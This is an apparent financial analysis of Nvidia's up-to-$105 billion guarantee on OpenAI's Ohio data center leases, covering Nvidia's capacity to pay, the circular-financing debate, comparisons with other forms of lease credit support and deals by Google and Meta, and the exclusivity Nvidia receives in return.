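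Nvidia's maximum exposure for Ohio was still $105 billion in November, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Its maximum exposure under all its guarantees rose by $9.5 billion, to about $118 billion, in the quarter that ended on October 25, so the amount for guarantees other than Ohio grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive and chief financial officer, said that the company would remain selective about further financing.

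### Whether Nvidia could pay

On July 26, Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities it could sell quickly. That would cover the $39.4 billion bill in the middle example but not the $63 billion one. It also had $33.4 billion of debt, $25 billion of which it borrowed in June.

Cash flow is a better measure, since Nvidia would have months to prepare for a large payment. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July 26. At that rate, Nvidia would need a little over three months to generate $39.4 billion, five months for $63 billion, and between eight and nine months for the full $105 billion.

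Nvidia's profit for the same six months was much higher, at $118 billion, but this overstates what it could spend. About $23.7 billion came from gains on its shares in other companies, most of which it had not sold. About $24.6 billion more was tied up in an increase in unpaid customer bills.

Nvidia could also return less money to its shareholders. In the first half of the year it spent $39 billion on share buybacks, almost exactly the bill in the middle example, and paid $6.3 billion in dividends. On November 17 it announced that it had returned another $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, when it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Its board had authorized it to buy back a further $227.3 billion of shares, more than twice the guarantee's cap.

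These figures are reassuring about 2026, but the guarantee covers roughly 2028 to 2050. Nvidia's business has changed quickly before. It earned only $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023, before demand for AI chips took off. A lender to the Ohio project is relying on Nvidia's finances in the 2030s, which nobody can predict from one very good year.

Nvidia's short-term outlook is strong. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, up from an earlier forecast of 70%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Its forecast gross margin for the current quarter is 71% to 72%, down from 74.8%, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

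Nvidia has made other large commitments that would draw on the same cash. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia normally pays its suppliers with money from selling the finished products. If demand collapsed, it could owe money for parts it no longer needed while landlords in Ohio were also claiming on the guarantee.

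The timing may help, because about $267 billion of the $279 billion in July was due by the end of January 2029, before the Ohio exposure should peak. Nvidia can also cancel or reschedule some of its orders. But it keeps making new commitments. According to Kerravala, Kress told investors in November that Nvidia's supply agreements now run through the end of the decade.

In a rough stress test that combines these risks, Nvidia's operating cash flow falls to half its recent rate, or about $74 billion a year, and it owes $63 billion on the Ohio lease. The bill would take about ten months of cash flow. Nvidia could probably still pay by suspending buybacks and borrowing, but its lenders would be worried about the same slump.

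### What else Nvidia would lose if OpenAI failed

If OpenAI defaulted on the Ohio lease, the guarantee payments would be only part of Nvidia's losses, because Nvidia also sells to OpenAI and has invested in it.

Kress estimated that the major frontier AI laboratories would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. That share of the October quarter's $107.6 billion is about $16 billion. For illustration, if half of that depends on OpenAI and Nvidia keeps 75% of its revenue as gross profit, losing OpenAI as a customer without replacing it would reduce Nvidia's gross profit by about $24 billion a year. In less than two years, the total loss would exceed the middle guarantee bill.

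Nvidia would probably make up some of those sales with other customers, because people who had used ChatGPT would move to other services, which would then need more chips. This would help least in an industry-wide slump.

It is unclear whether Kress's 15% includes the chips that cloud companies buy to rent to the laboratories. If it does not, Nvidia depends on the laboratories more than the figure suggests, because a cloud company that lost OpenAI as a customer would have little reason to order more chips until it had rented out the ones it already owned.

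Nvidia's investments would also lose value. In July, it held $47.9 billion of shares and similar stakes in companies, most of them private and presumably including OpenAI. It had also promised to invest another $25 billion in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, subject to certain conditions. Writing down the shares it already owned would reduce its profit but not its cash, so the loss should not be added directly to what it owes under the guarantee. But Nvidia would raise less money if it had to sell those shares.

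These losses would be closely linked because the guarantee, the chip sales, the stake in OpenAI and the shares in SB Energy all depend on OpenAI's success. The Ohio guarantee doesn't diversify the holdings of an investor who already owns Nvidia shares as a bet on AI, and it protects a lender with other loans to AI companies less than you might expect from Nvidia's size.

### Whether the financing is circular

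Critics of circular financing argue that Nvidia is helping to create the demand for its own chips. The strongest version of this argument starts with the Ohio guarantee, which gets the buildings financed and reserves them for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, which can spend that money on chips and rent. Nvidia will report the chip revenue as the systems are delivered, mostly around 2028 to 2030, but it will carry the risk from the guarantee for up to 20 years. Investors could therefore mistake sales that depend on Nvidia's own credit for evidence of independent demand.

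Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, set a well-known precedent in the late 1990s when it lent money to young telecom companies so they could buy its products. When many of those companies failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

Nvidia first replies that OpenAI pays the lease. This is a good answer to the claim that Nvidia is simply paying itself, because Nvidia pays the landlord nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI pays. The reply is less convincing about where OpenAI gets the money, since Nvidia is one of OpenAI's investors. It also doesn't answer the claim that the buildings would not exist without Nvidia's support. That claim is probably true, at least for buildings of this size on this schedule, and Nvidia gave much the same reason for offering the guarantee.

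Nvidia also says that it is "not making loans", which is true of the guarantee. Lucent had to provide money at the start, while Nvidia would pay only after a default and only for a shortfall. But Nvidia still takes on much of a lender's credit risk, because a bank that lends against the guarantee is relying on Nvidia to cover much of the loss if OpenAI fails.

A better argument for Nvidia than either of these is that the guarantee does not cover the chips, so someone still has to pay for the first generation of systems. If outside investors do so at their own risk, that is evidence that people other than Nvidia believe in the demand. The evidence would be weaker if Nvidia used its right to support the value of the chips too, or if much of the money came from Nvidia's own investment in OpenAI.

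Analysts disagree about how much weight to give each side. State of AI was skeptical and objected to the repayment loop, while The Next Web was more favorable and emphasized the buildings. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, which summarized a Jon Peddie Research article, took the middle position that Nvidia's commitments secure customers, power and capacity but increase its exposure to "financing and counterparty risk", meaning the risk that a partner fails to pay.

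Kerravala, writing about Nvidia's new leadership rather than the guarantee, argued that the company's advantage comes from the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips. If so, most customers would buy from Nvidia without financial help. Kress's 15% estimate supports this, because it suggests that most data center sales go to customers other than the laboratories that need such help.

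The charge is therefore right about risk, but it goes too far if it means that Nvidia's revenue is fake, because OpenAI wants the computing capacity and has to pay for the chips. Nvidia's future sales to the Ohio campus will still be riskier than ordinary sales, since Nvidia could collect the full price of the chips and also owe billions of dollars on the buildings that house them.

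## How it differs from ordinary lease credit support

Landlords usually protect themselves against a failing tenant with a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit, an insurer's bond or a guarantee from the tenant's parent company. These replace some of the money the tenant stops paying. Nvidia's guarantee mainly covers any shortfall in the building's value, so its cost depends much more on what the next tenant will pay. It is also unusual because it comes from a supplier, and because that supplier's main known reward is having the site reserved for its products.

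### The usual forms of lease support

| Form | What triggers payment | How much the landlord gets | Must the landlord seek a new tenant first? | Who repays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security deposit | The tenant's default | The cash on hand, often a few months' rent | No | Nobody, since the money was the tenant's |
| Letter of credit | The landlord presents the documents the letter requires | A fixed sum, often up to a year's rent | No | The tenant repays the bank |
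| Surety bond | A default that the insurer accepts or a court confirms | The proven loss, up to a limit | Usually not, but new rent reduces the loss | The tenant repays the insurer |
| Parent's guarantee | A missed payment or another broken duty | Everything the tenant owes, unless the guarantee has a cap | Usually not, but new rent may reduce the amount | The tenant, at least in theory |

A deposit is the quickest of these to draw on, because the landlord already has the cash, but it is usually small. Few tenants will leave even a year's rent with a landlord, let alone 20 years' rent.

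Under a letter of credit, the bank checks documents and does not investigate the facts. A typical letter for a lease requires only a signed statement from the landlord that the tenant has defaulted. The bank then has to pay within about a week, even if the tenant insists it owes nothing. The bank protects itself by holding the tenant's cash or by issuing letters only to customers with good credit. Most letters last a year and renew automatically. If the bank declines to renew and the tenant doesn't find a substitute, the landlord can usually draw the full amount, even if the tenant has never missed a payment.

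A surety bond is a similar promise from an insurer, but it is slower to collect on because the insurer can investigate the claim and generally use the tenant's defenses, such as arguing that the landlord broke the lease first. The insurer charges a premium and makes the tenant agree to repay any claim it pays.

A guarantee from the tenant's parent company is the broadest form of ordinary lease credit support, since it often covers repairs, taxes and damage as well as rent. Under a "guaranty of payment", the landlord can claim from the parent as soon as the tenant defaults. Under a "guaranty of collection", which is less common, the landlord has to try to collect from the tenant first. Nvidia's guarantee falls between the two, because the landlord generally has to pursue OpenAI's side at the same time but does not have to finish doing so before claiming from Nvidia.

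State law often determines whether a landlord must look for a new tenant. In *Frenchtown Square Partnership v. Lemstone* (2003), Ohio's supreme court held that commercial landlords must make reasonable efforts to relet unless the lease provides otherwise. New York's highest court had ruled the opposite way in *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole* (1995). New York law governs Nvidia's guaranty, but the buildings are in Ohio and the lease is not public. Nvidia avoided some of this uncertainty through the contract, which includes a duty to try to relet if Nvidia chooses that option and a duty to keep down the lease and power bills Nvidia might have to cover.

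### Why Ohio needed an extra layer

Nvidia's promise adds to two ordinary protections, the security deposit and a guarantee from the tenant's parent company. Neither would satisfy a lender on a deal this large. The deposit is unlikely to cover more than a small part of a 20-year lease. The parent has promised to cover everything the tenant owes, but it belongs to the same corporate group, so it would probably be in financial trouble at the same time as the tenant.

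The contract lets OpenAI replace Nvidia's guarantee with a letter of credit. But the bank issuing it would then take on OpenAI's credit risk, which is what the lenders wanted to avoid. US rules also generally limit a national bank's unsecured lending to one borrower to 15% of its capital, and letters of credit like this count toward the limit. To issue one for $105 billion, a bank would need $700 billion of capital, far more than any American bank has. A group of banks could share it, but each would want collateral from OpenAI or a high fee.

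Nvidia's guarantee protects the landlord less than a good letter of credit would if the backer's credit worsens. Landlords often require the bank issuing a letter of credit to keep a minimum credit rating, and make the tenant find another bank if the rating falls below it. The Ohio contract sets a minimum rating for any bank or insurer that replaces Nvidia, but its public text sets none for Nvidia itself and does not require Nvidia to post collateral if its finances worsen. Nvidia also does not have to send the landlord financial statements while it publishes them as a listed company. Unless a redacted clause adds protection, a landlord in 2040 would have to accept whatever Nvidia's credit was worth by then.

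### One default under three forms of support

Suppose a tenant pays $100 a year and stops with ten years left on its lease. The building is empty for a year, and then a new tenant takes it for the remaining nine years at $70 a year, or $630 in total. The landlord gets $370 less than the $1,000 it expected, losing $100 in the empty year and $30 in each of the next nine. This example ignores discounting and the landlord's other costs.

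A guarantor of the full rent pays all $370, starting with $100 in the first year. If the landlord instead holds a letter of credit worth one year's rent, the bank pays $100 at once and the landlord bears the other $270.

Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor pays only the amount by which the new lease falls short of the value it promised. If the promised value is $700 and the new lease counts as $630, the guarantor pays $70. The landlord ends up with $700, $300 less than the original tenant would have paid.

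The table adds a worse case, in which nobody rents or buys the building.

| Support | Payout if the new tenant pays $70 a year | Landlord's total | Payout if nobody takes the building | Landlord's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rent guarantee | $370 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Letter of credit for $100 | $100 | $730 | $100 | $100 |
| Residual value guarantee of $700 | $70 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

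The payouts differ because the rent guarantor promised the old rent, the bank promised a fixed sum, and the residual value guarantor promised a minimum total. The residual value guarantor is the most exposed to the market. Without the new tenant in the example, its payout rises tenfold, while the rent guarantor's rises by a factor of 2.7 and the bank's stays the same.

The promised value matters just as much. If it were $600, the residual value guarantor would owe nothing to a landlord with a new tenant at $70 a year. At $800 it would owe $170, and at $1,000 it would owe $370, the same as the rent guarantor. So a residual value guarantee is not always narrower than a rent guarantee. If the guaranteed values in Ohio start near the estimated present value of OpenAI's rent, as the size of the cap suggests they might, Nvidia's promise would at first be worth almost as much to a landlord as a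 rent guarantee. It would weaken later if the scheduled values fell faster than the value of the remaining rent.

The $70 also excludes the bills that Nvidia may have to cover after a default. If the guarantor in the example had to pay the $100 for the empty year too, its total would be $170, unless the formula credited that payment.

The forms also differ if the new tenant fails. Suppose it leaves after four years and the building stays empty for the last five. A rent guarantor that was still bound would owe another $350. A residual value guarantor on Nvidia's terms would already have paid its $70 and owe nothing more, so the landlord would lose the $350. A landlord with Nvidia's kind of guarantee should therefore care about the new tenant's credit as well as the rent it offers.

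### Residual value guarantees in other leases

Most residual value guarantees concern what an asset is worth when a lease ends as planned. Suppose a company leases a delivery van that costs $50,000, and both sides expect it to be worth $20,000 after four years. The company's payments cover the $30,000 decline, plus interest. In an "open-end" lease, which is common for business fleets, the company also guarantees the $20,000 resale value. If the van sells for $16,000, the company pays the $4,000 shortfall, and if it sells for $23,000, the company usually gets the extra $3,000.

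Most consumer car leases are "closed-end", so the driver returns the car and owes nothing if used-car prices have fallen. The leasing company bears that loss but can insure against it. Lessors of machinery can buy similar insurance. The insurer normally requires the lessor to show that the equipment is in the agreed condition, so that the policy covers losses from a weak market but not from poor maintenance.

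Companies also use these guarantees for property. In a "synthetic lease", investors finance a building and a company rents it for perhaps five to seven years. At the end, the company can buy the building or have it sold. If it sells for too little, the company pays the shortfall up to a limit. Nvidia gave such a guarantee as a tenant in 2015, when it arranged financing for a new building at its Santa Clara headquarters.

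A lessee that gives such a guarantee uses the asset every day and so has a reason to look after it. Nvidia will not run the Ohio buildings, so it has to rely on SB Energy and OpenAI to maintain them. Its guarantee also expires when the lease does, so the name "residual value guaranty" could mislead someone who knows the term from car or equipment leasing.

The closest precedents are probably in aviation, where manufacturers have supported the value of their own planes to help airlines finance them. Embraer, the Brazilian maker of regional jets, guaranteed some financiers a plane's value at the end of the financing. It gave others guarantees that applied if the airline defaulted, with the plane's remaining value deducted from what Embraer owed. The Ohio guarantee is much more like these default guarantees. When the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt in November 2011, Embraer took a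 charge of around $300 million, largely because of its support for jets it had sold to the group.

Embraer's position was easier than Nvidia's in some ways, because used planes have an established market and can be flown to a customer on another continent. The Ohio buildings can only be leased to a tenant that wants to be in Pike County.

### How other data center deals compare

Nvidia, Google and Meta have all supported data center leases in the past few years, but on different terms. The table lists the terms the companies disclosed when they announced or reported each deal.

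| Deal | Guarantor | Maximum | Length | What the guarantor gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Nvidia | $105 billion | Up to 20 years for each building | Exclusive use of the site for its designs |
| AI cloud companies' leases | Nvidia | $3.5 billion in July 2026 | Five to seven years | No fee disclosed |
| Fluidstack's leases from TeraWulf | Google | About $3.2 billion | Ten-year leases | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf |
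| Fluidstack's lease from Cipher Mining | Google | $1.4 billion | Ten-year lease | Warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher |
| Meta's leases in Louisiana | Meta | Capped, with no amount in the announcement | First 16 years of operation | A short lease that it can choose not to renew |

#### Nvidia's support for AI cloud companies

Nvidia's earlier guarantees are closer to ordinary rent guarantees than the Ohio deal is. They are for AI clouds, which are companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. In its August report, Nvidia described these guarantees as covering the partners' "data center lease obligations in the event of their default" and did not mention the value of the buildings.

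These guarantees are also safer for Nvidia, partly because the Ohio cap is 30 times larger. The partners have put $712 million in escrow, where neither side can freely use it, to offset some of Nvidia's potential losses. That is about 20% of the maximum loss. No such reserve behind OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia appears in the public documents on Ohio. It is also easier to judge whether a tenant will survive for seven years than for 20.

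The maximum should fall as the partners pay their rent, but it only went from $3.530 billion in January to $3.529 billion in July, perhaps because many of the leases had not started. The guarantees that Nvidia added outside Ohio by late October may not have the same terms or share of escrow.

Nvidia also supports AI clouds by agreeing to buy computing capacity that they cannot sell to anyone else. These commitments came to $36 billion in July, about ten times the lease guarantees. An AI cloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more for it, which reduces what Nvidia owes. This support is riskier than a guarantee in one way, because Nvidia might have to pay when demand is weak even if nobody has defaulted. But Nvidia will receive a share of the clouds' revenue from other customers if they meet certain criteria, so its financial return is clearer than in Ohio.

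A possible later deal would use another structure. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a data center that Nscale, a British AI cloud company, was planning for Anthropic. With a debt guarantee, lenders can normally claim directly from the guarantor when the borrower misses a payment, whereas in Ohio they would depend on the landlord's claim and the building's value. Anthropic could walk away from the Nscale project if the funding missed a deadline, so the talks were also about keeping Anthropic as the tenant.

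#### Google and Fluidstack

Google's support for Fluidstack, a young AI cloud company, is the most similar in purpose to Nvidia's guarantee. In August 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers, announced that Google would backstop about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at a site in western New York. The following month, Cipher Mining announced a $1.4 billion Google backstop for a Texas site. As in Ohio, the landlords needed to borrow, and lenders wanted a stronger company to back the tenant.

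In all three deals, the support also covers about half of the expected lease payments. Google's backstop covered about 48% of the roughly $6.7 billion in revenue that TeraWulf expected over its ten-year leases. For Cipher, the share was about 47%. Nvidia's cap is about half of the payments that SB Energy's forecast implies for the guaranteed buildings. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be because the parties in each case based the support on how much the landlord needed to borrow instead of on the total rent.

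The main difference is in how the landlords paid for the guarantees. Google received warrants to acquire shares in TeraWulf and Cipher, so those companies' shareholders can estimate the cost of the guarantees from the size of Google's potential stake. The cost is harder to estimate in Ohio because Nvidia benefits mainly by selling more chips.

#### Meta

Meta's guarantee in Louisiana has almost the same name as Nvidia's but addresses nearly the opposite problem, a short initial lease. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build the Hyperion campus for about $27 billion. Meta will rent it for an initial four years, with options to extend. Investors could not expect to recover $27 billion in that time, so Meta agreed to make a capped payment, based on the value of the campus at the time, if it left during the first 16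 years and certain conditions were met.

Meta's guarantee in Louisiana therefore protects investors if a financially healthy tenant decides to leave. It would be worth much less if Meta went bankrupt, because Meta is both the guarantor and the tenant. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio protects against a tenant that can't or won't pay, but it ends without a payment if OpenAI terminates a lease in accordance with its terms.

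A second guarantee of this type, for Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, was in the news on the same day as the Ohio deal. Smalera (2026), in *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*, put it at about $13 billion. The Ohio cap is about eight times larger, although the two guarantees may cover different events.

### What Nvidia gets in return

#### Exclusive use of its designs

The contract requires the site to exclusively use Nvidia's "reference architecture" for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. A reference architecture is a blueprint for combining processors, networking and other parts into a working system. The clause covers "accelerated computing hardware and compute technologies", so it probably allows ordinary servers and storage from other companies. Nvidia has not listed the exceptions to its exclusivity, and it redacted part of the clause.

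Public descriptions of the exclusivity vary. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Nvidia, called Nvidia the exclusive provider of AI computing for the campus, without mentioning the exceptions. Smalera referred at one point to exclusive rights in the first phase and at another to exclusive rights in an 8-gigawatt campus. If Nvidia has exclusivity on the part of the campus it does not yet guarantee, that right must come from an agreement other than the published guaranty.

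The clause does not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. OpenAI could leave racks empty or keep old chips longer, but it could not install a competitor's chips. It has alternatives for other sites, since it agreed in October 2025 to use AMD's chips on a large scale and to develop its own with Broadcom. The readable text also does not limit Nvidia's prices, so OpenAI would have less bargaining power when buying computers for this site than for one where it could switch suppliers.

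The exclusivity clause is worth only the profit on sales Nvidia would not have made without it. Suppose OpenAI would have used Nvidia's systems for 80% of the guaranteed buildings anyway. The clause would then account for the other 20% of the first generation of systems, or $30 billion to $40 billion of Nvidia's estimated sales. At a 75% gross margin, that is about $23 billion to $30 billion of profit. If OpenAI would have chosen Nvidia for the whole site anyway, the clause would have value only for later generations.

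The clause alone may not bind OpenAI. Several passages in the guaranty are written as promises by "Landlord and Tenant", but the form has signature lines only for Nvidia and the landlord. A contract does not normally bind a company that has not agreed to it. OpenAI has probably made the same promises in the lease or in a separate agreement with Nvidia, neither of which is public. If it has not, Nvidia would have to enforce the exclusivity through the landlord.

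Competition law could also be a risk over 20 years. Nvidia reported that regulators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere had asked about its partnerships and agreements with companies that develop AI models. Latham & Watkins listed antitrust lawyers on its deal team, but this is routine for a transaction of this size and does not show that anyone has challenged the deal.

#### A say over the contracts

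Nvidia can also influence the deal before it has to pay anything. Ordinary guarantors often have weaker rights to be notified of defaults and to cure them. A parent company that guarantees a lease, for example, might learn of a missed payment only when the landlord demands the money, and it may have no right to take over the lease.

Nvidia must approve in writing any change to the lease, the electricity purchase agreement or the transmission agreement. In an ordinary lease guarantee, the guarantor often agrees in advance to remain liable even if the landlord and tenant change the lease without its consent. If it has not agreed to that, an unapproved change can release it from the guarantee altogether. Under the Ohio contract, an unapproved change does not appear to cancel the guarantee, but Nvidia can disregard the new terms, even if it takes over the lease.

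This gives lenders some comfort, because they should not lose the whole guarantee over a careless amendment. But it also gives Nvidia, which sells OpenAI its chips, considerable power over the lease. OpenAI and SB Energy would need Nvidia's consent to delay some rent or extend a deadline. Nvidia redacted two sentences in this part of the contract that may limit how it can use that power.

#### Whether Nvidia charges a fee

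Nvidia has not disclosed whether anyone pays it a fee for the guarantee. In its quarterly report, it said it received only the exclusivity "in exchange for the guarantees", and the readable part of the contract includes no fee. The unpublished letter agreement could provide for one, or contain only other promises about the site.

If a bank charged 1% a year for a guarantee that started at $105 billion and fell in a straight line to zero over 20 years, the fees would total about $10.5 billion. A bank would probably charge more than 1%, given OpenAI's credit. If Nvidia charges nothing, it is giving up at least that much in the hope of earning more from chips.

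Nvidia is paying for its stake in SB Energy, so Smalera was only partly right to describe the stake as another thing Nvidia took in return for the guarantee. The clearest benefit is the 10% discount on Nvidia's first $1.5 billion purchase, which would be worth roughly $167 million, or less than 0.2% of the guarantee's cap. Nvidia would gain that amount only if SB Energy's stock market listing went ahead and the shares held their value.
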